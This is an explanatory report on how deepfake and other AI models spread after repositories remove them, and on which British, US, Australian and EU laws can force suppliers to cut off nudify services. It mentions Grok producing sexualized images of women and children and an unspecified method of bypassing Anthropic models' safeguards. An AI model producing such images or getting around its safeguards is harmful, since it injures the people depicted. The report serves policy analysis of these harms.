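Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 while it was trying to restore card payments, and researchers have since traced where some of the files went. Anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere, so the effect of a removal depends on how many copies exist, who hosts them and how easily a newcomer can find one.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

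Civitai had allowed models of real people since it opened in November 2022. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models that creators had tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024, with about 14.9 million downloads in total. Creators uploaded almost 2,400 of them in December 2024. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups. Some subjects were barely famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

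Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found a similar total by counting files with Civitai's own "person of interest" marker. The marker was on 33,804 LoRAs and similar add-on files, about 15 percent of all those on the site. Both counts miss models that nobody labeled.

Civitai's rules at the time banned sexual images of real people on the site but allowed models that could make them. A creator could publish a model of an actress as long as she was clothed in the sample pictures. Hugging Face's stricter rules barred content published without the consent of the people in it. Hawkins and colleagues found 197 models of real people on Hugging Face and 1,884 on Civitai among those they examined by hand.

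After the ban, about 5,000 of Civitai's celebrity models moved to Hugging Face, according to Wagner and Cetinic, who cite the journalist Emanuel Maiberg. That is about 15 percent of the celebrity models on Civitai at the end of 2024. If creators kept adding 2,400 a month, Civitai would have had about 45,000 by the time of the ban, and the share would be closer to 11 percent. Most of the models apparently did not reappear on Hugging Face, the largest alternative site, though these figures leave out smaller sites and private copies.

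Evidence from 4chan suggests that the ban moved some sharing elsewhere and inconvenienced users. *It Takes a Forum* found that mentions of model files and related tools rose briefly in July and August 2025 in a long-running thread about sexual fakes, and suggests that some sharing may have moved there from Civitai. But its data start on June 9, after the ban, so there is no pre-ban level for comparison.

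Users of the thread also complained. One wrote in July that people now had to make new celebrity models privately, and that models of two particular women could not be found. The guides that regulars shared linked to 156 LoRAs of 141 female celebrities, compared with the about 27,500 celebrity LoRAs that Civitai had hosted at the end of 2024. Many of the guides had gone offline by the time the researchers submitted their paper.

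Someone who can't find a model can train one. Some creators told Civitai users they had needed only 20 pictures, and one video tutorial advertised results in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The ban probably did more to stop people who relied on ready-made models than people who knew how to train their own.

### A count across eight repositories

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) measured how models spread among repositories after removals and rule changes. They searched eight sites for 99 keywords drawn from the repositories' rules and found 42,906 candidate files. Of these, 28,948 could turn text into images. They then had GPT-5 read each model's title, tags, description and sample pictures, and it classed 23,947 as tailored for a use that at least one major repository bans or restricts.

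That definition is broad, and a model could fall into several categories. About 76 percent of the models offered sexual or nude content, and 38 percent copied characters or other material that may infringe intellectual property. Only 935, or 4 percent, advertised the likeness of a real person, and 1,105 involved minors in sexual contexts. The largest group, 17,499 models, was for sexualized poses, which neither Civitai nor Hugging Face restricts. The study is therefore better evidence about adult material in general than about deepfakes.

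The total also includes duplicates, because Wang and colleagues counted each version of a model and each copy on another site separately. When they checked 500 models by hand, about 88 percent of the harmful categories GPT-5 had assigned were correct.

| Repository | Models for prohibited uses | Labeled as copied from another site |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 10,678 | None |
| CivArchive | 8,318 | 8,318 |
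| LiblibAI | 1,708 | 387 |
| Shakker | 1,015 | None |
| SeaArt | 806 | 750 |
| TensorArt | 781 | 305 |
| Hugging Face | 621 | None |
| ModelScope | 20 | None |

Repositories had mirrored 9,760 of the models, or 40.76 percent, from other sites. CivArchive accounts for most of these copies because it indexes models from elsewhere, so everything on it counts as a copy. Without CivArchive, the share falls to 1,442 of 15,629 models, or about 9 percent.

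Creators also spread models themselves. The descriptions of about 9 percent of the models linked to the same model on another site, and nearly half of those links led to Civitai. Other creators tried to prevent copying, including four who added 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the descriptions of 12 models, partly so that unauthorized copies might trigger the automatic filters on strictly moderated sites.

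### Models that survived in an archive

CivArchive began as a way to keep models available after Civitai and other sites removed them. It publishes no content rules and no procedure for requesting a removal. It mostly provides descriptions and links, while other companies store the files.

On April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules, CivArchive received a burst of model files copied from Civitai. Wang and colleagues give percentages instead of a total, but their figures imply at least about 580 copies that day. They call this a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where creators chose to publish.

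New uploads of such models to Civitai hardly changed, however, with 451 in April and 446 in May. Creators kept publishing there while someone copied their work to the archive. Hundreds of copies in one day look more like a bulk import than separate decisions. The timing suggests that the new rules prompted the import, but the record would look the same if the archive had started copying that day by coincidence.

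Civitai had removed 997 of the 8,318 archived models (11.99 percent), but people could still get them through CivArchive. The share of all removed models that survived is unknown, because nobody counted those that Civitai removed and the archive never copied. If Civitai had removed 2,000 models in total, about half would have survived in the archive, compared with about a tenth if it had removed 10,000.

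*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports a higher figure from 4chan's adult request board. The researchers collected working links to models that users had shared there in early 2026. Nearly all the links to sexual models led to one archive, which the paper does not name. The original host had deleted 63 percent of the models on that archive at least once. The sample includes only working links, so it excludes models that had vanished completely. Even so, people on the board relied heavily on copies of deleted files.

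### One host for thousands of copies

CivArchive's upload instructions direct people to store model files on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues followed the archive's Hugging Face links for 2,099 models and found 3,820 files. Only 424 accounts had uploaded these files, which were in 942 repositories (Hugging Face's term for users' project folders). Hugging Face could therefore remove thousands of files that other sites list, without CivArchive's help.

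About a third of the 942 repositories held more than 100 model files each, and two held the same 9,982 files, just under Hugging Face's limit of 10,000 per folder. Deleting one set would leave the other, but software can easily find exact copies.

Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report prohibited content, but these folders contain little that would alert them. About 80 percent had no description or an empty one, and fewer than 12 percent carried the site's label for adult material. Wang and colleagues recommend that repositories share digital fingerprints of the models they ban, so that each site could search its own storage without waiting for a complaint.

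Sharing fingerprints would work best where the sites' rules agree. All seven repositories with published rules restrict models of real people, so the fingerprint of a model removed under Civitai's 2025 ban should give Hugging Face grounds to act. The two sites differ on many other rules, such as those on models for explicit sexual content, which Civitai restricts and Hugging Face does not.

Deleting whole folders would be faster but would probably destroy a lot of lawful work. Wang and colleagues identified only 365 models for prohibited uses among the 9,982 files. Their keyword search would have missed some, but probably not thousands.

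Many of CivArchive's other links depend on Civitai keeping the file. CivArchive had direct download links for 5,764 models, and for 5,680 of those at least one link led to Civitai's own copy. Those links presumably stop working when Civitai deletes the file, so a model stays available only if someone has also stored it elsewhere.

Creators who sell their work also depend on outside services. Wang and colleagues found one group of 668 models, mostly pornography and copyrighted characters, spread across three sites. Nearly all their descriptions linked to the same two Google documents, an order form with prices for 649 characters and styles and a list of 914 completed commissions. If Google closed both, the creators could make new ones, but hundreds of published descriptions would link to dead pages.

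### What a repository can do short of deletion

Gorwa and Veale found that repositories hesitate to delete a model with any beneficial use and often prefer to make it harder to reach.

| Step | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the browser demo and one-click deployment | Hugging Face's first offer to the maker of GPT-4chan | People can still download the file |
| Block automated downloads | GitHub's rule for files that attackers are using to spread malware | People can still download the file by hand |
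| Require an account | GitHub, for a face-swap tool in 2018 | Accounts are easy to create |
| Lower the model's visibility | An option in Hugging Face's rules | Direct links still work |
| Require contact details and agreement to terms | Available to anyone who uploads to Hugging Face | Nobody checks the details |
| Admit only approved people | Meta's list of email addresses for Llama 2 | Someone must vet applicants, and one of them can leak the file |

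Most of these steps would deter curious beginners but barely slow anyone else. Gorwa and Veale suggest that unverified contact forms may be little more than "friction theatre", but they do not measure how many people any of the steps turned away. The steps are more useful for a model with many lawful users than for a LoRA that only reproduces one woman's face, because researchers can still get the model.

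New restrictions can also encourage copying. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour "downloading all the celebrities" before the site could remove them. In April 2024 Civitai launched Vault, private storage that let users keep access to a model after the site deleted it. It is unclear whether the 2025 ban covered models in users' Vaults.

DeepNude, an early nudify app, shows how long copies can last. Its creator withdrew it in 2019 after a public outcry, but other people rebuilt the underlying model and posted it on GitHub. GitHub quickly removed those copies under its rules against obscene content, but several copycat versions were on the site in the fall of 2023.

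Governments can also use repositories' removal powers to suppress lawful expression. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice, saying it broke a license condition against political use. Chinese authorities had asked GitHub to remove similar tools in 2021, and GitHub apparently left many of them available to users in Europe. A system for sharing lists of banned files would need some way to reject requests like these. Otherwise, if one site gave in, the others would remove the same files.

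### Language models that got away

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and gave the files only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later someone leaked the files by posting a download link on 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but people kept sharing the files, and programmers were soon running the smallest version on laptops. In July Meta released Llama 2, which it allowed most people and businesses to download.

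Microsoft had a similar problem with a model it had published on purpose. In August 2025 it released VibeVoice, which uses a small language model to turn text into long recordings in realistic voices. In early September Microsoft removed the speech-generating code from GitHub, saying that people had used it in ways that didn't match its intended purpose. The larger version of the model also disappeared from Microsoft's Hugging Face page. Other users had already copied both the code and the model, and their copies stayed online.

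Meta had better legal grounds for demanding removal than Microsoft did. Nobody had permission to republish LLaMA, so Meta could make copyright claims against the sites that hosted it. Microsoft had released VibeVoice under a license that lets anyone copy and redistribute it, and changing its mind did not cancel that permission. A repository could still remove copies of VibeVoice under its own rules, for example if it banned voice cloning without consent.

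Neither case shows how many people used the copies. A beginner who looked for VibeVoice after September 2025 had to find an unofficial version and trust whoever had posted it, which may have put some people off.

### How much memory a model needs

A downloaded model is useful only to someone who can run it, and the main limit is usually memory. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and the computer has to hold them while the model works:

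memory in gigabytes (GB) = parameters in billions × bytes per parameter

Developers often store each parameter in two bytes. Users can shrink a model by rounding its parameters to one byte or even half a byte, a technique called quantization that usually reduces quality somewhat.

| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL, for images | 2.6 billion | 2 | 5.2 GB |
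| LLaMA, smallest version | 7 billion | 0.5 | 3.5 GB |
| LLaMA, largest version | 65 billion | 0.5 | 32.5 GB |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 1 | 671 GB |
| A language model with a trillion parameters | 1 trillion | 0.5 | 500 GB |

Actual memory needs are somewhat higher, because the computer must also hold working data and other parts of the system. Cui and colleagues put the requirement at 8 GB for Stable Diffusion XL, which many home graphics cards have, and at 24 GB for Wan 2.1, an open-weight video generator. They consider 24 GB beyond many users' means.

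A powerful home graphics card has only about 32 GB of memory, so the trillion-parameter model would need 16 of them. One cheaper option is a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory that Apple sold in 2025 for about $10,000. Two of those could hold the model, though it would run much more slowly than in a data center. Few people will spend that much to avoid a chatbot's rules.

Hardware requirements therefore do little to stop people from making fake nude pictures. They do more to limit video, but people without the equipment can ask someone who has it. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests for sexual fakes on 4chan's request board over 41 days and found that other users had answered about 23 percent of them. A group of 61 users who posted under a name made a fifth of all the fakes.

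Removing models of celebrities also does little for the ordinary women who appear in many of these pictures. About 56 percent of the fakes that Cui and colleagues found showed people who were not public figures. The newer tools can work from one photograph of a person, so users don't need a model of that person.

### Open-weight models that most people reach through a host

The strongest open-weight language models may be too large for most users to run themselves. Moonshot, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026 and released its weights on November 4. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that by December 3 it led the open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, had a trillion parameters. If the new model is at least as large, its weights take up about 500 GB or more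 even at half a byte per parameter, and nearly everyone who uses it will do so through a company that runs it.

A company that runs a publicly available model as an online service can close a customer's account, filter requests and keep records of who sent them. It also depends on the same suppliers as any other online AI service, so an authority can put pressure on those suppliers just as it could if the model were secret.

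No single company controls an open-weight model. If Moonshot bans a customer, any other company with the necessary hardware can still offer that person the same model, whereas a customer banned by OpenAI loses access to its closed models, at least until they open another account. To block access to an open-weight model, an authority would have to persuade every host, including those abroad, or settle for making access less convenient.

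A user can also rent the hardware directly, though that means depending on a host again. If a model needs eight processors at $3 an hour each, it costs $24 an hour to run. A criminal group might pay that, but someone who wants an occasional conversation without filters probably won't.

Some safeguards stay with every copy of a model, unlike a host's filter, which covers only that host's own customers. Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Someone with enough computing power could train the missing skills back in.

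A company that hosts a model can restrict its use, but it has to choose to do so. Wang and colleagues found that two companies that run image models for other developers offered 3,930 of the models in their study. One of them, Runware, offered all but two of these models. The researchers matched models by name and identifier, so a few matches may be wrong. Neither company publishes how often customers use each model.

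If Runware dropped those models, every app that uses them through its service would lose them at once, including apps whose developers have never used a model repository. The developers could then download any remaining copies and run them on a rented server or their own computer, which is fairly easy for an image model with 2.6 billion parameters. A developer who lost access to a trillion-parameter language model would have to find another host.

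## What laws let authorities order

Most companies that dropped an AI service did so by choice or under informal pressure. No court told Apple to remove Talkie or ordered Civitai's card processor to drop the site. To compel a supplier that refuses to act, an authority needs a law that lets it do so. A law that covers several suppliers at once is more useful, because an operator can usually replace suppliers if it loses them one at a time.

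| Law | App store | Payment processor | Host or CDN | Internet provider | Model repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act, court orders | Yes, as a second step | Yes | Probably, though not named | Yes, as a second step | Only if it helps a regulated service run |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | No | No | No | No | Only for images that users post |
| Minnesota's 2026 nudification law | No | No | No | No | Models not covered |
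| EU Digital Services Act, notices | Must review a notice, decides for itself | No | Must review a notice, decides for itself | No | Must review a notice, decides for itself |
| Australia's Online Safety Act | Notices and a code of practice | No | Notices to remove illegal material | Only for extreme violent material | Duties to limit misuse |

The clearest gap in these laws concerns payment processors. Only the British law lets an authority order them to withdraw their services, although the campaign against counterfeit software suggests that they are among the hardest suppliers to replace.

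### How a British court order works

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. It can ask a court for a service restriction order, which makes other companies stop supporting a site. The process has several steps:

1. Ofcom shows that the site's operator is breaking a duty under the Act and that the breach is continuing.
2. It also shows that the operator has ignored its instructions, has not paid a fine or would probably not comply, or that the risk of harm is too serious to wait.
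3. It names the suppliers it wants the court to bind and gives evidence that each one helps to provide the service.
4. The court decides whether the order is proportionate to the risk of harm to people in the UK, taking account of the rights of the operator, the suppliers and the site's users.
5. The order sets a deadline and an expiry date. It can force a supplier to end an existing contract.

One application can name many suppliers, including companies outside the UK. The Act's examples are payment services, search engines, social platforms that carry the site's content, and advertising systems. The list omits hosts, but the definition covers any service that "facilitates the provision" of the site, directly or indirectly. So a court could probably order a CDN, or a company that runs image models for a nudify site, to withdraw its service, though no court appears to have decided this.

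If such an order fails to prevent significant harm, or would be unlikely to, Ofcom can ask for an access restriction order. Under section 146 of the Act, this order applies to companies that control access to the service, such as internet providers and app stores. As far as possible, it must not affect people's access to other internet services. That would make it hard to justify blocking an address that Cloudflare shares among many customers, which the Barcelona court allowed, so DNS blocking would fit the Act better.

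Both orders would work against a web app. For an Android app offered from the operator's own website, internet providers could also block the download page and the servers the app contacts. If someone has already downloaded a model and runs it at home, a court has no supplier to name.

Ofcom does not appear to have sought either kind of order against an AI service. In February 2026 it said it was unlikely to use site blocking routinely, given the possible effect on freedom of expression.

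### The same model, covered on one channel and not on another

Both orders depend on the operator breaking a duty, but many AI services have no relevant duty. The Act mainly covers services where users share content with one another, search services and publishers of pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that a chatbot is outside the Act if people can talk only to the chatbot, it does not search several websites, and it cannot generate pornography.

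This distinction determined what Ofcom could investigate after Grok produced sexualized images of women and children. Grok's images appeared in public posts on X, so Ofcom could examine whether X had done enough to keep illegal content away from users. It could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating the same images, because the Act generally doesn't cover images made in a private exchange unless they are pornographic, and even then the operator's duty is to keep children from seeing them. An operator could therefore lawfully shed some of its duties by moving from a social network to a private web app.

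A dedicated nudify site is easier to bring within the Act because it publishes pornography, but its duty is again to check users' ages. If it installed effective age checks, Ofcom would lose that ground for acting against it, even though the site could still make fake nude images of anyone its adult customers chose.

Parliament has filled part of this gap with criminal law. Since February 6, 2026, it has been an offense to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. In October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on further offenses that cover nudification tools themselves. The February law applies to a person in Britain whether the image comes from a website, a sideloaded app or a model on a home computer, so switching between them offers no legal protection. Police would still have to find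 out that the image exists, which is difficult if the person who made it never shares it.

### What operators did after Ofcom acted

The best-documented fine on a nudify operator is in Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025). Ofcom opened the case in May 2025 because Itai Tech's site seemed to have no effective age checks. The company ignored a formal request for information in June. In November Ofcom fined it £50,000 over the age checks and £5,000 for not answering in time. Itai Tech paid and blocked visitors with British internet addresses, and Ofcom closed the case in January 2026.

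The fine worked in Britain, though it took more than six months to arrive. People elsewhere, and anyone in Britain with a VPN, could presumably still use the site. The fine did not protect women in Britain from customers abroad who had their photographs.

Most fined operators have not paid. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a House of Lords committee, reported 31 fines on 11 providers by October, totalling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid £135,000 between them, less than 2 percent of the total, including £55,000 from Itai Tech. The figures cover all kinds of service, and Ofcom had begun with small, risky sites, most of them overseas. Ofcom expects larger companies to pay more readily.

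Two weeks later, Ofcom's chief executive told members of Parliament that four of the fined sites had geoblocked the UK and three were still running unchanged, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026).

X and xAI restricted Grok's image editing within days of Ofcom opening its investigation on January 12, 2026, much faster than Ofcom could complete its process. X promised to stop the undressing of real people in places where it is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). xAI's limits covered all Grok users, according to Muvija M's *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). Several other regulators were also pressing the two companies.

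The formal case has moved more slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) was still open in mid-October, after nine months, without a provisional finding. Ofcom had discovered that accounts without an age check could see some pornography on X in certain conditions. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom set that part aside to concentrate on illegal content.

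Ofcom blames some of the delay on its legal duties to consult, gather firm evidence and let companies respond. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Graham Smith (2026) thinks a law that gives a regulator wide powers is bound to include such safeguards. He notes that the Act's supporters call its enforcement ineffective, while its critics complain that it leads sites to remove too much and discourages small, low-risk forums. Powers to act faster would answer the supporters' complaint but probably make the problems the critics describe worse.

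### How a geoblock ends the case

The biggest weakness in the court orders is that Ofcom can seek them only while a breach is continuing, as a case about a suicide forum, which is not an AI service, has shown. Ofcom (2026) announced in July that it had fined the forum £950,000 and told its operator that it was preparing to ask a court to block the site. The forum already had a geoblock, but registered users in Britain could still log in without a VPN. After the forum closed that gap, Ofcom concluded that it could no longer go to court.

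Ofcom could not rely on the unpaid fine to seek an order, because the Act counts non-payment as a reason only while the original breach continues. Ofcom also considered a conditional order, which would take effect automatically if the geoblock was removed, but found that the Act does not provide for one.

A nudify operator could therefore escape an order against its payment companies by giving up its British customers. Suppose a site earns $100,000 a month, 5 percent of it from Britain. Blocking British visitors would cost the operator $5,000 a month, and Ofcom could no longer get an order against its suppliers. The threat of an order can still be enough to make a service leave Britain, but the operator controls the block and can quietly switch it off, so Ofcom has to keep checking.

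Griffiths listed changes that would make the orders harder to avoid:

| Change | What it would prevent |
|---|---|
| Orders against a service that has stopped breaking the rules but could easily resume | Switching a geoblock on until the regulator loses interest |
| Orders for an unpaid fine alone | Geoblocking the country and ignoring the debt |
| "Dynamic" orders that extend to copies of a site without a new hearing | Moving to a new domain |
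| A lower standard of proof for urgent interim orders | Operating for months during an investigation |
| A power to demand urgent interim action from an operator without going to court | Delay while a court considers the case |

Dynamic orders, which extend a block to new copies of a site without another court hearing, matter most for nudify sites, because a regulator that needed a hearing for each new address could not keep up with operators who hold several domains. These orders would also be the most open to error, since no judge would check whether each new site was really a copy.

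None of these changes would make a British order apply worldwide. When Ofcom tells an operator to change its service, section 133 of the Act limits the instruction to the service in the UK or as it affects UK users. Orders against suppliers have a similar limit wherever possible. A payment company could comply with such an order by refusing British cards, and a CDN by refusing British visitors. An ordinary host has no simple way to withdraw a server from one country, which may be a reason for a court not to make orders against hosts.

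### Collecting a fine abroad

An operator with no property in Britain can ignore a British fine fairly safely. To collect the money, Ofcom has to identify the people or assets behind the site, serve legal papers and persuade a foreign court to recognize the British judgment. To make this difficult, some operators have registered companies in places that publish little about owners, according to Griffiths.

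American courts may refuse to enforce foreign regulators' orders. 4chan sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. Tsai quotes 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, who says the court's opinion included remarks that cast doubt on whether Ofcom could enforce its powers in the United States. The remarks were not binding, and Byrne is not a neutral source. Two bills before Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would go further by letting Americans sue foreign regulators that target them.

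An order can also affect more people than the authorities intended. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez (2026) reports in *The Law of Stop* that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic trained a filter against that method, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

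The order worked within days because Anthropic is an American company with a lot to lose, and because it ran the models itself. A similar order could not have recalled an open-weight model.

### What American law reaches

The US government used export controls against Anthropic because the country has no general law for ordering a company to stop an AI system. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system. Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80 percent of them nobody had stopped the system. Where someone could have, cases of informational, economic and social harm usually lacked legal authority or an institution to use it. Those classifications depend on the models' judgment, but they fit the nudify market, where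 suppliers can technically cut off a site but seldom have a legal duty to.

Perez proposes an emergency power to order an interruption at the level of infrastructure, which would presumably include cloud companies.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only federal law aimed at sexual deepfakes. Since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours after someone reports that it was posted without consent. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. Because the Act deals with images after someone has posted them, it does not cover a nudify site that sends a picture privately to its customer. It also gives no one the power to order the site's host or payment processor to drop the site. The study that found more posting on three forums after the House passed the Act ended before the removal duty began, so it does not show how well the duty works.

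State laws also concentrate on individuals. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws on intimate deepfakes in 44 states and found that only five, or 7.9 percent, explicitly dealt with technology companies:

| State | What the law does |
|---|---|
| California | Requires social media platforms to give users a way to report sexual deepfakes of themselves |
| New York | Lets people seek a court order that makes a website remove their images |
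| Tennessee | Makes it an offense to possess, distribute or produce tools designed to create abusive material |
| Arkansas | Lets the attorney general sue the provider or developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes |
| Texas | Makes it an offense to create intimate deepfakes, and names AI developers in an exemption |

California and New York regulate sites that show the images. Texas mentions developers partly to protect them, which leaves only Tennessee and Arkansas with rules against the makers of the tools. Tennessee's law depends on what a tool was designed to do, while Arkansas's depends on how people have used it and whether the developer had reasonable safeguards. A nudify app that nobody has used yet could therefore break only Tennessee's law, and a general image generator with weak filters could break only Arkansas's.

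Tennessee's ban on possession is unusual because it could apply to someone who keeps a copy at home. It probably would not cover Stable Diffusion or most celebrity LoRAs, because their makers can say they designed them for something else.

Minnesota passed a broader law in May 2026, after the period covered by the count of 63. It bars anyone who owns or controls a "website, application, software, program, or other service" from nudifying images for users or letting users do so with the service. An operator that moved from the App Store to a sideloaded app or a website would have the same duty, and so would the owner of a general chatbot that nudifies images on request.

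Ding and colleagues read Minnesota's law as not covering the models themselves. On that reading, a repository could keep hosting a model that others use to make nude images, and Minnesota would have to act against each service built on it. The duty falls on the service's owner, not its suppliers, and finding the owner may be the hardest part of a case. An app store or payment processor is much easier to find, but the law doesn't make either responsible for an app it only sells or takes payments for.

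### Australia and the European Union

Australia puts more duties on intermediaries such as search engines and app stores. Under eSafety's *Online Content Scheme* (2025), the country's online safety regulator can in certain circumstances direct online services to remove material or access to it. For example, it can issue notices requiring a search engine to delete a link or an app store to stop offering an app.

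Separate codes and standards apply to different kinds of company, including app stores, messaging services and websites. The app store code requires stores to notify the regulator when they remove certain apps, according to eSafety (2025). A regulator could use those records to check whether a removed app comes back under another name, which is rarely possible from press reports.

The code for websites requires services that can generate sexual or other restricted material with AI to check users' ages. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* records two services that broke this rule, one in May 2026 and one in June. eSafety withheld their names for public safety reasons. It can respond to a breach by issuing a direction, formal warning or fine, accepting a binding promise to improve, or going to court.

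Warnings have worked against at least one nudify operator. In November 2025 eSafety announced that a company behind three popular nudify services had blocked Australian users after a formal warning. Like Itai Tech, the company withdrew from one country and kept operating in others. Around the same time, after eSafety raised concerns about misuse, Hugging Face changed its terms to require people who upload models to take steps to reduce the risks. This is one of the few cases of a regulator influencing a model repository.

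The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 to deal with nudification tools. The act mainly regulates companies that develop, sell or use AI systems, so it gives authorities little power over card processors or internet providers. The main EU law for app stores and hosts is the Digital Services Act. The German notice about DeepSeek under that law apparently led to no removal.

### Why it is hard to check that a model is gone

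An authority can also order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had built with customers' photographs and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

A sworn statement is often the best available evidence that a company has deleted a model. An inspector can confirm that the model's files are gone from a particular server but can't rule out a copy elsewhere. The company may also have used the model to make others, for example by training it further or by using its answers to train a smaller model. An order that covered only the original files would miss these.

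Testing the company's service from outside gives only limited evidence of whether it has deleted a banned model. If a nudify site stops producing nude pictures, its operator may have deleted the model or may only have added a filter that it can later remove. If the site still produces them, it may be running a different model. An inspector who had a copy of the banned model could give the copy and the site the same instructions and compare the results. A close match would be good evidence that the operator had kept the model, but a poor match would prove little because a small amount of extra training can change a model's output.

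Deletion orders are therefore most credible against a company that has property and a reputation to lose, and employees who might report it for falsely claiming to have complied. An anonymous operator has little to fear from lying.

A deletion order for a published open-weight model would reach only the developer's own copies. A regulator could more easily check whether repositories had removed files that match a digital fingerprint, as Wang and colleagues recommend, but a slight change to a file gives it a new fingerprint.
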